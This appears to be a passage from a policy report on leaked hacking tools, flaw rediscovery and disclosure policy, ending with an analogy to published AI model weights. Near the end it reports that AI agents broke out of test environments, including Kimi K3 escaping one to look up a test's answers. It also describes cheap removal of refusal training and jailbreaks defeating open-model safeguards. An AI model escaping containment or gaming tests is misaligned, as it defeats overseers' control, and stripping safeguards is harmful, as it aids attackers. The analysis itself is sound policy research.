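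### The arrest of Kimwolf's alleged operator

On 20 May 2026 Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on a US extradition warrant. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which had identified Butler as Kimwolf's operator in February, reports that police had searched Butler's home and seized devices on the day of the March operation. US prosecutors charged Butler with one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries up to ten years in prison. Canadian prosecutors brought three charges of their own. CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* reported that Butler was awaiting extradition.

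The arrest came two months after the seizures, so it cannot explain why Kimwolf's servers went quiet. It may have stopped an operator from rebuilding, which a seizure alone does not do. But Nokia says that more than two dozen other groups were exploiting the same proxy flaw after the arrest, and that many devices still lacked a fix. If prosecutors are right about Butler, the arrest removed the first person to exploit the flaw on a large scale, but others had already learned the method.

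### Moobot after 2024

In February 2024 US authorities carried out a court-approved operation against a Moobot botnet of home and office routers, which Russian military intelligence had also used. Agents used the malware itself to delete harmful files from the routers, and temporarily changed their settings to block remote access. This went further than seizing a server because it removed malware from other people's devices. Owners still had to change their passwords to stop attackers from returning.

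More than two years later, on 30 July 2026, somebody left open a web server folder containing Moobot's source code, other attack tools and records of their use. According to Censys' *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (2026), a linked command server in Amsterdam issued more than 500 short attack orders during August. Censys thinks the operator was a criminal working for money and found no connection to a state.

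This does not show that the 2024 botnet recovered. The folder contained instructions in Chinese for building Moobot, which led Censys to suggest that several parties may have the source code. The new operator could have started without any of the routers, servers or people from the earlier botnet. In that case, the 2024 operation may have succeeded completely against the earlier botnet without making the next one any harder to build.

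The source code also helps explain how Russian intelligence could have used a criminal botnet. It contained an unused function for downloading and running other programs on infected devices. Censys considers this the most plausible way the Russians could have installed their own malware, but does not know whether they broke into the command server or made a deal with its operator.

### What made disabling possible

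Disabling a tool lasted longest when someone could fix the flaw it exploited, because a patch stops every variant that depends on that flaw. Edited copies of WannaCry could evade the kill switch, but they still relied on unpatched versions of Windows.

Many home devices have no single company that can write a patch and send it to everyone, as Microsoft can for Windows. Censys traces part of the problem to the way manufacturers build the devices. A chip maker supplies basic software with its chip, and another company adds its own features and brand without necessarily updating the basic software. In July 2026 more than 500,000 devices and servers on the internet were still running Boa, a web server program whose developers abandoned it in 2005. Owners usually cannot replace Boa themselves, because the manufacturer supplies all the software as a single locked package. If the manufacturer has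 stopped supporting the product, no update will come.

A patch also has to reach the machine. Automatic updates such as Deutsche Telekom's shorten the time when most machines are vulnerable, and they patch machines whose owners would never have done it themselves. In the earlier example, there would be fewer than 50,000 machines left that nobody updates and that stay vulnerable for years.

Police can act fastest against botnets with central command servers, because seizing the servers can disable millions of infected devices without their owners' help. But success depends on how the operator designed the botnet, and it lasts only until somebody sets up another server. Seizure also cannot stop WannaCry, which spread without a command server, or Hajime and Mozi, which have none.

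## Marginal effect: how much harm the leaks added

The losses that companies reported after NotPetya and the hundreds of thousands of computers that WannaCry infected are totals, which include harm that the attackers might have done anyway with other tools. The marginal effect of a leak is the harm that would not have occurred without it. If thieves use a copied master key to rob 100 flats, and would have broken into 30 of them anyway, the key's marginal effect is 70 robberies.

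Any estimate of the harm the leak added depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. If the thieves had never published the NSA's files, the NSA would probably still have warned Microsoft, and Windows users would still have had a patch in March 2017. If nobody had stolen the files, the NSA would not have had that reason to warn anyone, and the flaw behind EternalBlue might have gone unpatched for years. The theft therefore had a benefit to weigh against its harm. The effect of publication is easier to judge, since the patch would probably have been available either way.

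### The sceptical case

A sceptic can argue that the leaks added little harm. The flaws existed before anyone published the tools, and other people might have found them. Microsoft had already released a patch when WannaCry struck, so the victims were exposed partly through neglect.

Attackers also had other ways in. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the US research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) point out that most attacks use flaws that are already public. Emails that trick people into revealing information usually need no software flaw. Unpatched machines were not new either. Nearly a million computers still carried the Windows worm Conficker six years after its discovery.

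These points are true, but they mean the leaks added little harm only if the same attackers would have done similar harm at about the same time by other means. There is unusually good evidence on this question for WannaCry.

### WannaCry before EternalBlue

On 10 February 2017, three months before the outbreak, attackers used WannaCry against one organisation. According to Symantec's *WannaCry ransomware attacks show strong links to Lazarus group*, they stole passwords with a version of Mimikatz, the tool NotPetya later used. A separate program then used them to copy the ransomware to other machines. WannaCry infected more than 100 computers within two minutes.

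From 27 March the attackers infected at least five more organisations in different industries and countries. The attack on one victim took about a week. The attackers installed a backdoor, waited three days, looked for interesting computers, waited two more days, and studied the network again before copying the ransomware across it.

Symantec found the earlier versions of WannaCry almost identical to the May version except in how they spread. The same group probably ran them all. This is close to a natural experiment, in which outside events change one factor and leave the others much as they were. The outside event was the Shadow Brokers' publication of EternalBlue on 14 April.

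Before the leak, Symantec knew of at least six victim organisations. Even if each had lost 100 computers, as the first did, the total would be about 600, compared with at least 200,000 in May. Stolen passwords could spread the malware very quickly inside a network, so the exploit mattered mainly because it carried the malware from one organisation to the next without anyone repeating that week's work.

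The comparison has weaknesses. Symantec could count only the victims it knew about, and the early attacks may have been trials for a larger campaign. The group could also have made its own exploit by studying Microsoft's March patch. Ablon and Bogart found that skilled developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. But the group was still relying on stolen passwords after the patch came out, and the exploit it later added was the leaked one. The leak therefore appears to have added nearly all of WannaCry's damage.

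### What EternalBlue added to NotPetya

NotPetya would have been destructive even without the leaked exploits, because it could also spread with stolen passwords. The February WannaCry attack showed how fast malware can spread by that method alone.

NotPetya spread using both EternalBlue and stolen passwords. A machine it entered with EternalBlue could hold passwords to other machines, and from those it could use EternalBlue again. The damage therefore can't be divided between the two methods.

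Suppose, for illustration, that NotPetya infected 1,000 machines on a network, and would have infected 600 with stolen passwords alone or 300 with exploits alone. Without the exploits there would have been 400 fewer infections, and without the password theft 700 fewer. These marginal effects add up to 1,100, more than the number of infected machines. It would be wrong to attribute all of NotPetya's estimated $10 billion in damage to either EternalBlue or password theft alone.

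The leak probably added a substantial share of NotPetya's damage, but well short of all of it. The published loss figures cannot narrow this estimate because companies did not report how the malware reached each machine.

### Botnets before and without the Mirai release

Botnets that guessed default passwords, such as Bashlite, existed before Mirai. Jha's own botnet had also attacked OVH and KrebsOnSecurity before he released the code, so the release did not cause any of that earlier harm.

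The attack on Dyn, three weeks after the release of Mirai's source code, is a better candidate for harm that the release added. The group behind the attack appears to have run Mirai unchanged, yet its botnet was at least as large as Jha's. Without the release, the group would have had to use a weaker program such as Bashlite, which tried far fewer logins, or find someone able to write a better one.

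Still, the number of new botnets overstates the harm added by the release. Mirai shut down rival malware on the devices it infected, so operators were partly taking devices from one another. Without the release, Jha or someone running Bashlite would probably have controlled many of the cameras in the later botnets. The extra harm came mainly from operators who reached new devices, as Daniel Kaye did with home routers, or who attacked targets that Jha would have left alone.

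The release's effect also becomes harder to establish with time. One can reasonably blame it for an attack in October 2016, but by 2026 somebody else would very likely have written and shared a comparable program anyway. The release may therefore have made some of the later harm happen sooner without adding to the total.

### How often others find a secret flaw

The sceptic claims that others might have found the flaws the NSA knew about. Independently finding a flaw that another party already knows is called rediscovery. Two estimates of how often it happens, both published in 2017, differ widely.

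Ablon and Bogart obtained data on 207 exploits from a private group they call BUSBY, which had collected them between 2002 and 2016. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, BUSBY's members worked in both the "gray" market, which supplies governments, and the "white" market, which supplies software makers. Ablon and Bogart imagined an organisation that checked its stock at regular intervals and discarded every exploit whose flaw had become public. In the median year it would have discarded 5.76 per cent of its stock.

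In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and internal records of more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a cryptography library. The software's makers had rated nearly all of them high or critical in severity. The study counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, and found an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent.

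| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Exploits that a private group kept | Flaws that people reported to software makers |
| What counts | An outsider makes the flaw public | Two parties report the same flaw |
| Rate over about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate over a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |
| Rate over 14 years | About 40% | No figure |

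The studies looked at different flaws. Many researchers search Chrome and Android, often for rewards, and one widely publicised flaw can draw them to the same part of the code. About 60 per cent of BUSBY's exploits attacked software whose source code is secret, mostly Microsoft's. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups also search differently, by reading code closely, while public researchers often use fuzzing, which feeds a program random data until it crashes.

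Both methods miss cases. Criminals who find a flaw do not report it, and researchers have little reason to report one that already has a patch, so Herr and colleagues think their rate is too low. But the rate is too high if it counts researchers who were following the same public hints, because their discoveries were not independent. Ablon and Bogart measured the overlap between a private collection and public knowledge. They say the overlap between a government's collection and a rival's, which is what a government wants to know, could be higher or lower.

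The gap between the studies is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, using a model in which the risk is the same every year. In that model the chance of exposure within one year is:

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

This is more than twice RAND's other yearly figure, 5.76 per cent, and close to the 12.7 per cent that Herr and colleagues found. RAND's survival estimate uses 127 exploits and leaves out those in abandoned software, while the 5.76 per cent is a median over a larger set that includes exploits of unknown status.

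The NSA kept EternalBlue for more than five years. If the chance that somebody else would expose its flaw was 5.76 per cent a year, the chance over five years was about 26 per cent. At 13.5 per cent a year, it was about 52 per cent. Even 26 per cent is a considerable risk for a flaw in such widely used software.

This doesn't help the sceptic much, however. If an outside researcher had found the flaw and reported it, Microsoft would have patched it, and the leak would have done less harm. The sceptic's argument works only if an attacker would have found the flaw in time to replace the leaked exploit in the eleven weeks between the leak and NotPetya. RAND's figure for rediscovery within 90 days is below 1 per cent, and even the higher rates of Herr and colleagues make it unlikely for any one flaw.

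Rediscovery rates also leave out copying, which is probably how Buckeye and APT31 got their versions of the NSA's exploits. Herr and colleagues calculated a rate of 20 per cent for the April 2017 leak, because one of its five serious flaws had already been found and patched, but they advise readers to treat that figure sceptically. The known losses of NSA exploits came mostly through copying, so an agency that considers only rediscovery will underestimate its risk.

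### AI systems that find flaws

The 2017 estimates describe a period when people did most of the searching for flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that, since the AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. The number of flaws made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025.

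The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that a system from the software security company Chainguard confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run with Mythos. Most of the flaws let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in, as EternalBlue did.

The kinds of flaws are changing too, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported from the same study that flaws found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. Spies and worm writers value such flaws most, so the flaws an agency most wants to keep secret may be the ones most at risk of discovery.

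No published figure shows how much rediscovery has increased. If the risk to each secret flaw had doubled along with the number of published flaws, the average life of a secret flaw, which RAND put at 6.9 years, would fall to about three and a half, and the yearly chance of exposure would rise from 13.5 to 25 per cent. This is only an illustration, because many of the newly published flaws are in software that interests no agency.

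The risk could also more than double. Ablon and Bogart partly explained the low overlap by differences in how people search, and those differences shrink when many people give the same code to the same model. Herr and colleagues had similarly argued that once a fuzzer is widely available, malicious searchers are more likely to be using it too. But if programs contain an enormous number of flaws, even very fast searchers could keep finding different ones.

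Faster discovery of flaws would reduce the marginal effect of a future leak, because attackers could sooner find the same flaw or an equally good one themselves. A leaked exploit could still do harm, because it would save attackers work and owners who cannot keep up with patches would stay exposed to publicly known flaws. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July 2026 monthly release, and Hendrix and Faler report that hurried patching may have caused outages at several large organisations in November.

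### The argument over keeping flaws secret

Two days after WannaCry appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He said governments should report flaws to software makers, not store, sell or exploit them. Microsoft had an interest in drawing attention away from flaws in its own product, but Smith was right that customers cannot defend themselves against a flaw that only an intelligence agency knows about.

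Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator and earlier the head of the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Such targets install patches, so an agency often cannot reach them through flaws that are already public.

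US officials settle individual cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the interests that different parts of the government have in a flaw. In November 2017 the White House published the charter for this process, which The Washington Times (2017) described as its first public explanation of how the government decides. A board with members from several departments and agencies considers each newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, and decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for a time. It weighs four groups of factors:

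- the danger to the public, including how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely adversaries are to discover or acquire knowledge of it, and whether a patch would reach users;
- the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and whether other means would serve as well;
- the damage to the government's relations with companies if they learned that it had kept the flaw;
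- the effect on relations with other countries.

The process has serious limits. Its charter exempts some flaws, including those the government obtained under agreements that forbid sharing them, so an agency can buy an exploit that the board never considers. Individual decisions are normally secret, so outsiders can't check how the board weighs the factors. The process is also executive policy, not law, so a president can change it.

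Lawfare reports that David Aitel and Matt Tait, who worked for the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, argue that the process for deciding whether to disclose flaws is "ill-equipped" to settle such technical and operational questions. Lawfare adds that if flaws last a long time and others rarely find them, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose any from the NSA's stock.

The board's decisions therefore depend heavily on a rediscovery rate that nobody outside the government has measured for the NSA's own flaws. In the July 2017 version of *Taking Stock*, Herr and colleagues estimated that rediscovery of US government secrets might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They removed the estimate in October, explaining that public research had not established how government-held flaws differ from others.

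Agreeing on the rate would not settle the dispute. Ablon and Bogart point out that a low rate may mean that flaws are hard to find, so a secret one is fairly safe. It may also mean that flaws are plentiful, so fixing one gives the public little extra protection. Either explanation favours keeping flaws secret. But any rate above zero leaves some chance of severe harm, which is an argument for disclosure. The NSA tools leaked in April 2017 included four exploits for the same Windows service, so fixing one flaw would have left the agency, or a thief, with others.

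Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the wave of AI-found flaws demands changes to the process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. If flaws stay secret for half as long, the expected intelligence value of keeping one secret falls and the chance that an adversary also has it rises. Decisions to keep flaws secret would then need more frequent review.

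### Blame for keeping a flaw and for losing a tool

The NSA chose to keep the flaw behind EternalBlue secret, and it failed to stop somebody from taking the exploit. Either could have happened without the other, though critics often treat them as one offence.

The argument against keeping the flaw secret is that earlier disclosure would have protected people however the exploit later got out. If the NSA had told Microsoft in 2012, when it already had EternalBlue, Microsoft would still have been supporting Windows XP, and owners of every affected version would have had about five years to install the patch. Some would never have installed it, but WannaCry would have had far fewer machines to attack. But the agency would have given up more than five years of intelligence, and outsiders cannot judge how valuable that was.

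The NSA's loss of the tool is harder to defend than its decision to keep the flaw secret, because poor security serves no intelligence purpose. Better protection of the files would have prevented WannaCry from using EternalBlue even if the NSA had still not disclosed the flaw. Someone else could still have found the flaw independently, or a target could have captured the tool.

The Equities Process mainly covers the decision whether to keep a flaw secret. Its board can consider how likely an adversary is to learn of a flaw, but it doesn't run the servers or vet the employees that protect the exploit. An agency with a sound disclosure policy can still lose its tools, and Hayden's remark in May 2017 implies that it should hold them only if it can keep them secure.

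An agency that loses a tool can still reduce the harm by warning the software's maker, as the NSA did. But if the NSA already knew in August 2016 that EternalBlue was among the stolen files, an earlier warning could have given users much more than a month to install the patch.

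## The argument from leaked code to leaked AI model weights

People have long said that hacking tools cannot be recalled once released, and they now say the same of AI models. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that open models "can't be recalled once they are downloaded". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls publishing a model irreversible. An AI model is a very different kind of file from EternalBlue or Mirai, so each step of the comparison needs checking.

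A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the program predicts text well. Almost everything the model can do depends on that file, and anyone who has it and suitable hardware can run the model. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processing by specialised chips, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate cost about $6 million, but copying the finished file takes only a download.

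Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of data to change its behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own letters. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, which researchers call refusal training, but later fine-tuning can undo this.

Model weights are like a compiled program in that nobody can simply read them to find out what the model has learned. But changing them takes only examples and computing time, so in practice they are as adaptable as source code.

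Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or app, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an open-source model should also come with enough information and code for outsiders to study how it was made. Many open-weight models are released without that material.

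The argument from hacking tools to weights has four premises:

1. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can keep it, run it and share it without the maker.
2. Holders can adapt their copies cheaply, so action against one version leaves the others.
3. The measures that limited hacking tools, such as patches and the seizure of command servers, have no equal for weights.
4. The copies add harm that would not have happened without them.

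The conclusion is that no central recall works once something is published, so anyone who wants to prevent the harm has to act before publication. The argument depends on the premise about harm, because a published dictionary can't be recalled either.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA family of language models to researchers who asked for access and agreed not to use it commercially. The models had between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, and the family did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case.

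A week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, through which people pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single website held the copy everybody was downloading. Somebody proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub. Users also put the models on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Meta sent takedown requests.

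Takedown requests could reach the websites but not the people who already had the files, as happened with the Shadow Brokers' files on GitHub. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer and the sites that host a model can together stop further downloads from those sites, but cannot revoke existing copies or stop people from passing them on. They cite LLaMA as evidence that limits on who may use a model are hard to enforce.

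The LLaMA leak is weaker evidence about closed models. Meta had chosen to give the files to outsiders, any of whom could have passed them on, whereas a company that never lets the weights leave its servers has to trust fewer people. Meta itself gave up trying to control access, and in July 2023 it published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### Hardware and hosts

Keeping and sharing a copy of a model takes only disk space, but running it takes memory. If each weight is compressed to half a byte, as is common, the smallest LLaMA model fits into 3.5 gigabytes. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran it on a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and would need about 1,400 gigabytes at the same compression, 400 times as much. Running it would take a server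 with many specialised chips.

The first objection to the argument is that people who can't afford such a server have to rent one, and the companies that rent them out are few enough to regulate. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish general cloud services, which do not necessarily know what their customers run, from companies that specialise in hosting models. The specialists know which models they offer, so developers could work with them to monitor use.

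Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already places commercial obligations on businesses that offer the model as a service and earn above a certain amount, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A government could also require these businesses to screen requests for help with attacks.

Price alone does not stop attackers from using AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one full run at about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

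Regulating hosts would therefore hinder an ordinary criminal who wants to use a very large model. It would do little against a government or a rich gang with its own hardware, or against anybody who uses a host in a country without such rules. It would also become less effective as smaller models improved. The largest LLaMA model had little more than a third of GPT-3's 175 billion weights and came out less than three years later. The hardware objection weakens only the claim that anyone can run a copy, since people without the hardware can still keep and share one.

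### How cheaply people change a model

In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, at a cost they put below $600, and called the result Alpaca. Later that month researchers from several universities made Vicuna from a larger LLaMA model, with a training cost of about $300. Both projects turned a raw model into something close to a chatbot for little money, after Meta had paid for the expensive initial training. Academics could apply to Meta for the weights, so these projects are not evidence of what the leak itself added.

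Nobody can count all the derivatives of an open model. Hugging Face shows which models on its site descend from which others, but it relies largely on what uploaders declare, much as the count of 116 Mirai branches relied on names that malware authors chose. Models that people adapt and keep to themselves are not listed anywhere.

The most important changes here are those that remove a developer's safeguards. AISI reports that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, and that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026. If Hugging Face deleted one version without safeguards, someone with the original could make another for about that amount.

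Many attackers would not need to change GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against the protected versions of Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. The result is still plausible, because AISI easily got past the safeguards of the other open-weight models it tested.

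Kapoor and colleagues note that similar problems arise when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model on its servers. In that case, though, the company can withdraw the service when it discovers the misuse.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but leaves the underlying abilities in place. A developer can instead try to prevent an ability from forming by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. Anyone who wanted the ability would then have to collect the material and pay for the training, which should cost more than removing the refusals. If this works, the claim that holders of leaked weights can cheaply adapt their copies is only partly true.

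In October 2026, Moonshot announced cuts to the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as fears grew that more autonomous AI would accelerate hacking (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). In July, government testers at UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found that the safeguards on Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

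*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did. The company noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its later training grew. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but the security exercises make that hard to accept without qualification.

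Moonshot removed the security material from both stages, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained with that material. The test used recently announced vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with normal protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to get its own code running.

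| Model | Published weights? | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Yes | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | No | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the removal | Promised by 4 November 2026 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Yes | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the score would have been 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3's. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still succeeded at 81 per cent of them.

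This was a mild test of the objection. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training, so the removal affected only what Moonshot added, and whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security stayed in the weights. Moonshot also did not publish how much it would cost an outsider to restore the lost ability through training, which is the figure the objection depends on. Hacking may also be especially hard to leave out because so much of it is ordinary programming skill. A dangerous ability that depends on a separate body of knowledge might be easier to leave out.

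Even a perfect removal would have had a limited effect, because attackers could still download DeepSeek's model, the most capable free model on this test (bottom row of the table). Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid extending what attackers could do with freely available models, a narrower aim than preventing misuse, and by its own figures it met that aim.

### Patches, servers and the spread of copies

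Microsoft could patch the one Windows flaw that EternalBlue depended on, but a model that looks for flaws doesn't depend on any particular one. Vonk describes an experiment in which an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular web browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Patching those flaws would protect the browser's users from that page, but the model could still look for others.

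Weights also don't need a command server. Police could disrupt the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets by seizing their command servers, but only the holder controls a model running on the holder's own machine. The weights file contains no check like the one that let Marcus Hutchins stop WannaCry.

Defenders lose another advantage they had against malware. Mirai left a copy of itself on every device it infected, so researchers could collect samples. A model stays with the attacker, and the victim receives only what the attacker made with it, such as an exploit or a convincing email. Defenders therefore have no way to recognise which version of the model was used.

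Developers of closed models can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. AISI points out that all of these measures require control over access, which a developer permanently loses when it publishes a model. Anthropic, for instance, screens requests to Claude for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close an account, but no such filter or cut-off exists for a downloaded model, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026).

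In other respects, weights are less troublesome than malware because they do not spread by themselves. Every device that Mirai infected searched for others to infect, whereas a model is copied only when somebody decides to download it. A 1,400-gigabyte file that needs specialised chips would also be poorly suited to spreading as a worm.

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) recounts that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, have broken out of test environments in 2026 and attacked outside systems. Kimi K3 escaped from one such environment to look up a test's answers online, according to Constantin. Attacking a computer is different from installing a working copy of the model on it. Malware could instead contact a model running on another computer, but it would then depend on that computer much as Mirai depended on its command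 server, and the host could cut it off.

Models also become outdated. An independent evaluation described in Lawfare found that Kimi 2.5, Moonshot's strongest model in early 2026, was competitive with the closed models of the previous two months on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Newer open-weight models soon outperformed it.

| Open-weight model | Announced in 2026 | Result on hacking tests | Reported by |
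|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi 2.5 | January | Competitive on structured tasks, weaker at finding and exploiting flaws | Lawfare |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Level with closed models 4 to 7 months older; reached step 11 of 32 in the simulated network | AISI, UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | Reached step 17 of 32 on average; completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview | Vonk |
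| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | Solved 81% of Moonshot's own exploit tasks | Constantin |

The rows come from different tests, so they do not form a single scale. However, UK AISI and CAISI's two results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from the same simulated network, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Defenders benefit less when a model ages than when an exploit loses its effectiveness. An old model can still do everything it could do on the day of its release, and is worse only relative to newer ones. A criminal looking for machines that nobody has updated can still use it. The model that replaces it can usually be downloaded too, so the capabilities available to attackers grow over time.

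Defenders can, however, use a model to find and fix some flaws before attackers do. Suppose a model can find 200 flaws in a program. If the program's makers run the model first and fix 150 of them, attackers who get the model afterwards can find only the other 50 and any that later updates introduce. The fixes come close to making the model useless against that program, and they protect people from every copy of the model, including copies nobody knows about.

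Anthropic tried to give defenders that head start in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai did something similar on a smaller scale. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, and it started a service that uses the model to search code for flaws.

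GLM-5.3 came only four months after Claude Mythos Preview and nearly matched it at building exploits. In July, AISI had found a similar delay of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned then that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, but according to Anthropic's figures, one did within weeks.

After a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to fix it and owners have to install the patch, and AI systems have been finding flaws faster than people can deal with them. The claim that nothing limits weights as patches limited EternalBlue is too strong, but finding and fixing flaws before the weights are out would take a great deal of work from many people in a few months.

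### Whether the copies add harm

Kapoor and colleagues call the harm that open models would add their marginal risk: the increase in risk beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already pose. It is the same comparison as the marginal effect of a leak, made in advance. They propose that any study of a particular kind of misuse should take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
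2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add to this.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, on subjects from email scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. An incomplete study may still have reached the right answer, but it cannot show on its own that open models make matters worse. For instance, showing that an open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens establishes little if a search engine gives the same information.

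Kapoor and colleagues assessed two kinds of misuse, with opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and in early 2024 there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open models.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and such models run on a laptop or phone. Developers of closed image models can enforce limits that users of open ones easily avoid. They thought it generally infeasible to stop the spread of the underlying models, but feasible to act against the distribution of versions adapted for this purpose. Such action leaves the other versions in circulation, as the argument predicts,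 but it can still reduce harm because many people who would use a ready-made version would not make one.

The low rating for flaw-finding depended on assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The first assumption still held in the autumn of 2026, because closed models were ahead, though by a smaller margin than before. The third looked much less safe. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that it also helps defenders.

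That judgment is about what the model can do, but the argument requires evidence of harm. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied on 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

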